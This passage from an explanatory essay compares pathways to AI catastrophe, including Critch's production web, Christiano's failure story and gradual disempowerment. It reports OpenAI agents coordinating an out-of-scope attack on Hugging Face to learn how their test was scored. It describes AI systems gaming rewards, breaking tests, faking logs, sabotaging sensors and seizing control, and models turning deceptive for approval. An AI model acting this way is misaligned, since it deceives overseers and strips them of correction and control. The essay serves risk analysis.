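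These changes fit the theory, but other trends could explain them, such as the spread of index funds or the growth of a few very large technology companies. Meng and Chen ran several checks against such explanations and regard the result as suggestive. The comparison ends just after ChatGPT appeared, so it provides almost no evidence about language models. Quarterly reports are also too infrequent to show a crash that lasts minutes, and the paper's detailed crash figures come from its own model.

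Neither study observed language models trading in a real market. Real traders have different goals, time horizons and sources of information, and some profit by finding errors that others share. In the Flash Crash, for example, buyers returned within minutes. A more severe failure would need false information or feedback strong enough to mislead or bankrupt those buyers too, and neither study measured how likely that is.

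### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The simulated traders influenced one another only through the price, but AI agents can also communicate directly. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how their test was scored. Over 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part, though many recognised that it was out of scope.

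The agents were all pursuing the same proxy, a passing score, and many had tasks they could not complete as instructed. The attack then spread through messages, and participation rose from about 20% of the board's active agents to over 90% in a day.

But messages spread an attack only if the agents reading them are willing to join, and these agents were very similar. About 95% of them ran on one internal model, and almost all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many were inclined to help their "peers", and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Researchers would have to repeat the test with unrelated models, or with the same model and no board, to separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the shared disposition.

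Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. We therefore don't know how much further they would have gone.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They did not study how training had produced the behaviour. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and some of its errors went unnoticed for a while. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

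## Automated firms in competition: the production web and gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think competition between companies could take control away from people, even if no company intends it and no AI system plans it. Competition might seem to protect people from joint failures, because rival companies have different owners, different software and good reasons to expose one another's mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, by contrast, were mostly copies of one model.

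### Andrew Critch's production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch described this possibility in a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" means many actors share power. His main story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that rely on it make deals faster, and the rest fall behind.

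Largely automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities then start trading with one another, and new manufacturers use robots to build almost anything. Together they form a "production web", a group of companies that can meet all their needs by trading among themselves. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

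For a long time people benefit, because goods are cheap and plentiful. Each company pursues something like maximum production in its industry, but its software's real objective is hidden in a huge set of numbers that developers tuned in the early years to improve business results. The companies stop using human-run banks because they are too slow, so regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Courts are little help, since they judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are better off, and low prices suggest that they are. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the machines are benefiting people or only keeping them content.

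By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, and people die out.

Critch retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask for a shutdown, but to enforce one, governments would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the fastest version, factories are building more factories little more than a year after the release of some automated bargaining software. Meanwhile,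 the automated organisations win people over with free houses and favourable news.

### A process that continues whoever carries it out

Each version ends the same way because the same pressure to produce more drives it. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue when disturbed, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out each part. His everyday example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead the way at different times. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than persuading one person to leave the group.

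Suppose one company in the production web requires a person to approve every major decision. If this slows the company down, its customers move to faster rivals, and the economy ends up about as automated as it would have been without the requirement. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (writing as tkgilbert), who helped Critch develop the idea, argued that such outcomes are better explained by roles, such as producer and consumer, than by the choices of particular firms. He would ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or captured regulators.

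Critch gives war as another example. Two countries build systems that detect an attack and automatically retaliate with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and everybody dies. In a second version, human officers make the decision, but they have public instructions to retaliate and the faulty system misinforms them, so the result is the same. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, and less distrust between the countries would make any accident less dangerous. Critch thinks people arguably need both to improve each system and to change the conditions in which the systems interact.

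### Christiano's story of success on every measure

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. It follows the same logic as Part I of his 2019 essay, but in this story people are much better at fixing their measures.

AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons. At first, people can understand and judge their plans. Later the plans become too complicated, so people judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid, whether products sell, and whether cities stay safe in war games.

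In one early failure, an AI adviser puts a client's savings into a fraud. In another, a factory colludes with its auditors to report income that doesn't exist. In a third, drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because the enemy can fake reports that everything there is fine. People respond sensibly to each failure. They penalise the adviser when someone discovers the fraud, audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras. The systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later, as well as anything that looks suspicious now.

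These repairs work for a long time, and people become healthier and happier by every measure they have. Some are frightened, but a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. People also train AI watchdogs to look for danger, but a watchdog trained to find frightening stories can always produce one, and people eventually can't tell which are true. If they send an AI auditor to investigate, it reports either that there is no problem or that there is one it can't explain to them.

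In the end, the systems for detecting trouble fail completely, and no report shows it. Machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the records with false ones that always show good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Better sensors could not have prevented this, because the machines that designed new sensors were working to score well on the existing measures. Only people could anticipate new kinds of trouble, and they were much too slow.

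Christiano did not consider this the most likely future. In his story, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He suspected that real institutions might collapse much earlier amid fraud and theft. The world in the story changes completely in about three years, and he thought the scenario would be much less frightening if people had longer to solve the problems.

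### Would a company with aligned AI abandon its shareholders?

The two stories have similar plots, but the failures in them have different causes. Christiano said that every machine in his story is misaligned, because it looks for outcomes that people will judge to be good in hindsight. A machine that sabotages a sensor, for example, is plainly acting against its operators' wishes. In Critch's story, each machine could be doing roughly what its owner asked.

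Christiano found this hard to accept. In the discussion below Critch's post, he argued that a company with aligned AI would also automate, trade with other automated companies and invest efficiently, but its shareholders would still own the proceeds, and they would want food, water and air. In his view, competition explains why companies produce a great deal, but not why shareholders would never use what the companies produce. He added that an aligned AI chief executive that saw disaster coming would tell its board.

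Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree, and boards would give some of it up to stay competitive. At first, the AI chief executive would meet the board regularly to check that its decisions matched what the board wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to stop holding them, even after it warned that its decisions would then match the board's wishes less closely. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

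To show how small faults add up, Critch noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people valued, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain. But if a company's board could fully correct its course after every 1,000 decisions, the loss between corrections would stay below about 10%. The argument therefore holds only if boards permanently give up their checks or lose the ability to correct what they find.

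Christiano replied that an AI system that keeps its board content while drifting from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment, which alignment research is meant to prevent. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement was about how hard the checks would be. On this view, if a small team could do a check in a couple of days, the AI would be only slightly misaligned, and competition would be mostly to blame for skipping it. If a check took a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the problem would be mainly technical.

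They also disagreed about how much a company gains by ignoring human values. Christiano imagined someone who reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If growth is proportional to the rate of reinvestment, the fall is nearer a third.) People who consumed a little of their income would therefore lose very little influence.

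Growing more slowly would cost companies far more. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal wealth, but one grows at half the rate of the other because people check its decisions. When the faster group has grown 10,000-fold, the slower group has grown only 100-fold and owns about 1% of their combined wealth. Critch agreed that supporting people would be cheap in the long run, but he thought ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on.

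One reason Critch gave was that organisations with a simple shared aim, such as growth, might cooperate more easily than those with complicated human aims. Christiano asked for an example and argued that American and Chinese companies making the same product would not share their know-how freely, because a company that gave it away would lose to one that sold it. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that served their shareholders could make the same deal, so his example doesn't explain why ruthless companies would win.

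Carl Shulman thought governments would step in. The United States, its main allies and China produced roughly 40% of the world's output and had legal and physical power over companies within their borders. If aligned AI advisers warned these countries' leaders that everyone, including the leaders, was about to die, he expected the leaders to act, much as they had avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century.

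A commenter suggested that leaders might trust AI to handle a military crisis because it was good at other things, only to find that it was bad at bargaining. Shulman doubted that AI powerful enough to be given such authority would be so bad at predicting the result.

Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument if AI systems give their owners honest answers to direct questions. An owner who can ask "Will this plan leave us without drinking water?" and trust the reply is much better off than anyone in either story. But developers can't yet assume such honesty. OpenAI released a chatbot that told users what they wanted to hear, and Anthropic's experimental model hid its aims from a user who asked about them.

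### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if AI systems follow instructions. The paper gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do. People control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and these institutions can't work without human labour and thought. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them because they have never lived without it.

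In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies make things people want because people have money, and most people have it because companies need their work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people, employers may no longer need them for the remaining tasks. The change could also speed itself up, since students and employers have less reason to invest in a skill they expect AI to replace.

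Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer than they are today but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because automated companies can pay more for land, energy and raw materials.

Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A general strike that halves the work done in a month would cost it 45% of that month's revenue. If only 10% of its revenue came from taxing people's work, the same strike would cost it 5%, and it would have much less reason to listen to the strikers. Automated police and soldiers would remove another check on the government, because human ones sometimes refuse orders.

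The closest existing parallel is a rentier state, which lives largely on income such as oil revenue. It can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without taxing its citizens much, and it tends to respond less to what citizens want. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions may survive when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes. Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, courts and army, though, so we can't infer from it what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

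The argument about culture is similar. Ideas and customs have so far needed people to spread them, and a custom that ruined its community usually disappeared with it. AI systems could keep a harmful idea in circulation without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but the personality spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

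### Whether people would notice and resist

People who noticed what was happening might try to use one institution to protect themselves from another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. They would be safe only as long as the government chose to keep paying. AI companies could also use their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades.

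This reply shows that checks and balances can fail, but not that they usually will. Many countries eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places despite the industry's money. Kulveit and colleagues would probably point out that those governments still needed healthy workers and the votes of people who disliked smoke. The disagreement is then about whether people would pass strong laws while they still had the power to enforce them.

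Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios treat technology as the main force in history and people as its passive subjects. He examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar account by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it collapses. In his view, both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as organised opposition, and so describe a society that slides into catastrophe without serious resistance.

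Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Even a sound bank will fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who expected AI to take their jobs might strike or demand new laws before it could. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation that very advanced AI is approaching. He thinks the most serious disruptions may come from such reactions as well as from the technology itself.

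The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss boycotts, strikes, protests and revolution, and argue that AI would weaken each of them. But Jedlička is right that they spend much more effort explaining why resistance would fail than how it might succeed. Fear of losing work might lead people to organise, or it might lead them to abandon the training that would have kept them useful to employers.

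More conflict would make a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily make people safer. In his 2019 essay, Christiano treated war and disaster as the most likely triggers for a sudden breakdown. A country in severe conflict over automation might give automated police more power, or it might pass laws that preserve human control. Jedlička uses historical comparisons to widen the range of possible futures considered, so they don't show which of these outcomes is more likely.

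### An experiment on competing for approval

Researchers can test whether competition for an audience makes a model less honest, even though they can't run an experiment on a whole economy. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about systems that nobody can leave, even though everyone hates them.

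The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of political candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom chose the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the first model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the simulated people thought of each message.

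They tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table shows results for the second method. "Deceptive" means that a sales pitch misrepresented the product or that a political or social media message contained disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
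|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist language in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts. Nine of the ten measures of misconduct rose, while Llama's social media disinformation fell. El and Zou report that the problems appeared even though they had told the models to be truthful.

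The false claims were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of at least 78. The simulated audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't reward accuracy. Its approval was a proxy for quality, like the thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT.

El and Zou emphasise percentage increases, which can make the effect look larger than it was. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 188.6%, or about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's deceptive sales pitches rose by 14%, or about three more in 1,024. In a rough calculation that treats each figure as a sample of 1,024 separate messages, only the rise in Qwen's disinformation is clearly too large to be chance. Most of the other changes were also increases, so they are stronger evidence together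 than individually.

The gains in persuasion carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou checked. Participants compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, but they didn't actually buy anything. Real customers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, and they may stop trusting a company that keeps lying.

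The experiment is also weaker evidence about competition than its title suggests. Each model learned from contests between its own messages, and the experiment included no companies that could go bankrupt, copy one another or agree on rules. It supports one step in the stories by Critch and Christiano, that rewarding a system for success with an audience can make it less honest even if nobody asks it to lie, but it doesn't test whether honest companies would be driven out of a market.

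### How the stories combine the two pathways

Christiano's 2021 story joins the two pathways most closely. For years, AI systems over-optimise the reports people use to judge them. Then the sensors and the institutions that rely on them fail together. Developers have trained all the systems to prevent bad reports, and sabotaging the sensors serves that aim for every one of them, so they don't need a secret agreement to act together.

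The production web also begins with a proxy, since its companies pursue production as a stand-in for human benefit. But the companies don't have to break down at the same time to cause harm. Factories keep running and deals keep going through while the resources people need disappear. Critch's accidental war, in which one country's mistaken attack sets off the other's retaliation, is closer to an ordinary correlated failure.

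Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit well as either proxy over-optimisation or correlated failure. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems that pursued harmful incentives would make the problem worse, but their basic argument doesn't depend on such systems. Even if every AI worker did exactly what its employer wanted, people would still lose their wages and the bargaining power that came with them. Neither a more accurate reward model nor a backup system would restore that power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event.

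The warning signs would also differ. In Christiano's story, the official figures stay good to the end because the machines control them. In gradual disempowerment, the figures could be accurate, and anyone could see workers' share of national income falling year after year. But total output and most people's standard of living might also be rising quickly, so a government could conclude from the same figures that its policies were working.

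## Which pathway is more plausible

Researchers can't test either pathway by letting it play out, so they have asked experts for probabilities and argued about the assumptions behind each pathway. The arguments are more informative than the probabilities.

### What the 2021 survey found

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, published in June 2021, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations working on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each scenario was to have been the cause. The options were a takeover by a single hostile system, the scenarios in the two parts of Christiano's essay, war, misuse and "other scenarios".

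The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios that involve misaligned AI. On these figures, neither of Christiano's pathways is clearly more likely.

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. For the single hostile system, a quarter of respondents said 5% or less and a quarter said 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The average distance from the mean was 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. Respondents also had little confidence in their own numbers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair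 die).

The survey can't show how likely any of these catastrophes is. A researcher who assigned 10% to simultaneous failure would put that scenario at 2% overall if they thought AI had a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but at 0.1% if they thought the chance was 1%.

The wording also makes the slow pathway look rarer than it may be. The scenario based on Part I excluded any case in which either takeover scenario also occurred. If people spent years losing control to systems that optimised the wrong measures, and those systems then seized power, the case would count only as a takeover. Christiano thought this was the main way the slow failure would become permanent.

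The survey's definition of "catastrophe" covered cases where people suffer because they failed to develop a helpful AI in time. The researchers tested their questions in about ten trial interviews, according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, but they later accepted that respondents might not have read the definition that way. The respondents also answered in 2020, before any of the experiments with modern chatbots.

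### What forecasters expected in 2026

Two larger panels have since made forecasts, though neither was asked about these scenarios. The MIT study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to late 2030. The experts gave misaligned AI about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe without new precautions, and 9% with practical, cost-effective ones.

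Neither pathway has its own category in the study. Over-optimised proxies could fall under misalignment, overreliance on AI or loss of human agency. The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, puts cascading failures in the same category as conflict and collusion between AI systems.

We also can't add the risks up. The experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If 18 risks of 10% each were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because the outcomes are probably correlated and they never asked the experts for a combined probability. Several experts could have been imagining the same disaster under different headings.

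The threshold matters just as much, because losses of $100 billion are enough to count as a catastrophe in this study. An outage about 19 times as expensive as CrowdStrike's would qualify, even if everyone was back at work within a month.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Those errors would be more like the CrowdStrike outage than like AI turning against people, although a single faulty system could also kill 50 people.

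The larger disaster was AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2050 at 5% if AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, and at 1% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. Such forecasts leave out much of the slow pathway, because people could lose control of their institutions without many of them dying.

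Christiano's 2023 estimates include futures in which people survive. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and expected most people to die in about half of those cases. He added 9% for mass deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other permanent mistakes during very fast change. Together, these gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He warned that the numbers were rough guesses, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

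His figures don't separate the two pathways either. A slow loss of control would fall under the 22% if it ended in takeover and under the 15% if it didn't. The 15% also covers every other kind of lasting mistake, which suggests that he thought takeover was the more likely ending.

### Whether harm appears while people can still act

The best argument against both pathways is that people would notice the problems before they became catastrophic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. Organisations are slow to trust new technology with dangerous work, so a system has to prove itself on less risky tasks first. A system that takes instructions too literally or ignores common sense should fail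 at those tasks, long before anyone lets it run a power grid.

The real incidents mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI and CrowdStrike both discovered their mistakes quickly. But CrowdStrike's Falcon had also worked properly for a long time on the kind of important computers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to protect, and a good record is reassuring only about conditions that have already occurred. The earlier, slower increase in ChatGPT's flattery also lasted for months.

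Using these incidents as evidence at all is a problem, because we only know about the ones somebody noticed. If a proxy had misled an institution for ten years without anyone noticing, it would not be on the list.

Christiano responds to the argument that correcting small failures could teach a system to avoid only small failures. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described increasingly serious ways to earn an undeserved reward. A system could flatter the person judging it, write code that breaks the tests, create false logs, or replace the software that engineers use to inspect a server. In the most serious case, AI systems could together disempower everyone who might lower their scores.

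If people eventually discover a trick and mark it down, the trick lowers the system's score. The only trick they can't mark down is one that leaves nobody able to correct the system. Training against the others could therefore produce a system that behaves well, or one that misbehaves only when nobody can correct it. Both would have the same clean record, and Christiano did not know which one training would produce.

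He still expected researchers to find clear experimental evidence before a disaster if the problem was real. Anthropic's experiment is a partial example, since its tests detected misconduct soon after the model learned to cheat. He was less sure that people would respond, and doubted that developers would abandon language models even if one threatened to murder a user's family. Forecasters disagree about this too. Some surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

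Governments can at least act quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic had already released both models, and the order did not restrict Americans' access.

### Whether better models fail together more often

More accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes, though faulty test questions may explain part of this. But they also make fewer mistakes, so it isn't obvious whether joint failures become more common as models improve.

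Suppose two models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, so both are wrong 1% of the time. A few years later, each is wrong only 2% of the time, but the second is wrong on half the questions that the first gets wrong, so both are still wrong 1% of the time. Each model makes a fifth as many errors, yet a company that uses one to check the other is no safer than before. It may even be in more danger, because its staff will have learned to trust the pair.

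This makes ordinary joint failures more plausible, but Christiano's version also requires the systems to share a motive. Different companies that train their models in similar ways could give them the same bad habits. However, attempts to repeat Anthropic's experiment on other models had mixed results, so models that learn the same trick don't necessarily develop the same character.

### Whether systems would gain from a breakdown

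Ngo questioned how the systems would coordinate a simultaneous coup. In his 2023 talk, Christiano described two situations that could each be stable. In one, every system behaves well because the others would stop any that didn't. In the other, so many systems have joined the coup that nothing deters the rest.

A simple model shows how hard this would be to predict. In it, each of 100 systems joins a revolt once a certain number of others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on. The first system acts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. If only the second system were changed, so that it needed two others instead of one, the first would act alone and people would switch it off. The two groups are almost identical, and no test of their average behaviour would reveal which one was dangerous.

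If 100 copies of a single model would each join a revolt only after 20 others had, none would start one, so the group would look perfectly safe. But if a cyberattack corrupted 20 of them and made them revolt, the other 80 would join at once.

The attack by OpenAI's agents is some evidence that misconduct can spread in this way, but it is much weaker evidence about the motive, since the agents were trying to pass a test. No case so far involves systems that expected to hold more power after a breakdown than before it.

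The sudden pathway also assumes that a system would wait before acting on its motive. Christiano pointed out that a system whose only goal was to control its own computer for 30 seconds would seize it at the first chance, so people would see many small, strange failures and could learn from them. The dangerous systems would be those that could wait. This assumption has the least evidence of any behind the sudden pathway, and the distinctive part of Christiano's account depends on it.

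### How fast AI improves, and who controls it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would say that the choice between the pathways hardly matters. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and do not choose the goals that result. They argue that a superhuman system would pursue its own goals and that people would be in its way. They think we can foresee the result of a conflict with such a system without knowing how it would happen, just as a beginner playing chess against a strong computer can predict who will win but not which moves the computer will make.

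Their best argument is that developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, but the methods have to work on the first system that is strong enough. If the methods fail then, nobody gets another attempt. This seriously weakens any reassurance from the recoveries in 2010, 2024 and 2025, which all involved software that could not have prevented its own removal.

The argument doesn't establish how different the first dangerous system would be from those before it. If abilities grow gradually, developers could study nearly dangerous systems, with help from other AI. If abilities increase suddenly, those studies may not help much. Yudkowsky and Soares are also far more certain than the evidence allows. Christiano, who takes the danger seriously, said in 2023 that he had very little idea how hard it would be to prevent takeover, and that he had seen no argument that convinced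 him takeover was the strong default.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, such as an abrupt takeover of this kind, from "accumulative" ones, in which smaller harms build up. Christiano's account includes elements of both, because years of growing dependence come before the sudden breakdown.

Which pathway is more plausible depends partly on how fast AI progresses. A sudden jump inside one company would make the single hostile system more likely, because nobody else would have anything comparable to oppose it with. If AI improved quickly but spread through the economy first, Christiano's pathways would be more likely. If it spread over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people would have more time to notice bad proxies and keep other ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds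 of failure and recover, because nobody knows which danger will turn out to be real.

If most of the world relied on one company's model, one fault could reach everyone, but that company could also withdraw the model, as OpenAI did. If 50 companies supplied different models, most faults would reach fewer people. The worst arrangement might be 50 companies whose models all shared a flaw, because nobody could recall them all, and any company that withdrew its model would lose customers to the others. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies partly because this would create single points of failure.

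The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious than any of these authors. It lists loss of control among the possible malfunctions of AI, and effects on jobs and human autonomy among its systemic risks. Published in February, it judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working independently. It noted that models increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which makes reassuring results harder to trust. The attack on Hugging Face five months later fits the report's judgement of what AI systems could do, since the agents went well outside their permitted task but were stopped within days.

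### What the cases can and can't support

The slow pathway has better evidence for its early stages, because over-optimisation has appeared in controlled experiments and in a widely used product. Marklund and colleagues' theorem adds a reason to expect trouble from extremely capable systems, under assumptions that may not hold. But in every real case, someone had another way to judge the results and could change course.

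Ordinary correlated failures have caused more damage than over-optimised proxies, and have caused it more suddenly. They are the most likely source of a very expensive disaster in the next few decades. But people recovered from both the Flash Crash and the CrowdStrike outage.

Each pathway therefore lacks something the other could supply. A shared proxy could keep the official figures looking good while people grew more dependent on AI, and a joint failure could then do damage they were no longer equipped to repair. This combination is less likely than either a bad proxy or a large outage alone, because it needs both. But it seems a more plausible route to an irreversible outcome than either pathway by itself.

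Some of the cases compared in the table show that a mechanism exists, but that doesn't show that it can grow into a catastrophe. The harm goes unstopped only in the hypothetical scenarios.

| Case | Proxy | Source of correlation | Who noticed | What stopped the harm | Pathway it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2019 essay (scenario) | Profit, complaints to police, reported satisfaction | Shared motive, then contagion after a shock | Much of the public, but without agreement | Nothing | Both, by argument only |
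| ChatGPT update, 2025 (incident) | Users' ratings | One model served everyone | Some testers, then users | OpenAI restored an earlier version | Wrong measures, early stage |
| Reward-model experiments and the 2026 theorem | Reward model's score | Not studied | Researchers with a separate measure of quality | Stopping early, in the experiments | Wrong measures |
| Anthropic's cheating model, 2025 (experiment) | Passing programming tests | Not studied, but similar training could spread the habit | Researchers testing for misconduct | Permission to cheat during training prevented much of it | A possible link between the two |
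| Flash Crash, 2010, and CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (incidents) | Trading volume in 2010; no clear proxy in 2024 | Contagion in 2010; common cause in 2024 | Traders and exchanges; CrowdStrike and its customers | A pause and returning buyers, possibly helped by labels on late trades; withdrawal of the file and repairs by hand | Simultaneous failure, without influence-seeking |
| Language models acting alike (experiments), and OpenAI's agents, 2026 (incident) | A passing test score, for the agents | Similar models; messages between agents | Researchers; Hugging Face | Most agents stopped running, and Hugging Face locked out the rest | Simultaneous failure, with no sign of a lasting drive for power |
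| Production web and gradual disempowerment (scenarios) | Production; none needed for gradual disempowerment | Competition | Many people, but too late or without agreement | Nothing | Slow loss of control, partly outside both pathways |

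## Guarding against each pathway

OpenAI and CrowdStrike both recovered by returning to something that still worked. Organisations can prepare for such recoveries and prevent some of the failures that require them, but the two pathways mostly need different preparations. Checking a proxy against better evidence does little to keep services running when every system stops, and a spare system doesn't help if nobody knows the first one is giving bad results.

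### A hospital group with one triage model

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a group of twenty hospitals uses a single AI model for triage, deciding how urgently each emergency patient needs care. Each hospital sees 200 emergency patients a day, and 10 of them are urgently ill. The model gives every patient a score from 1 (treat at once) to 5 (can wait), and each score has a time limit.

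The group wants shorter waits, so its supplier tunes the model to raise the share of patients seen within their time limit. The share rises from 80% to 88%. But the model can raise it by giving patients less urgent scores, which allow longer waits. Before the change, the model marked 10% of urgently ill patients as able to wait, or 20 a day across the group. Afterwards it marks 15%, or 30 a day.

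The group has another weakness too. A fault that stops the model could stop it in all twenty hospitals at once.

### Catching bad triage scores

The group could also count how many patients with low-urgency scores later need intensive care. Giving sick patients less urgent scores would improve the first measure but worsen this one. A second measure helps only if the same trick doesn't improve it too. Meta's live test of its social chatbot was independent in this way, but OpenAI's A/B test was not. Both incidents support using independent measures, though neither company had set out to test them.

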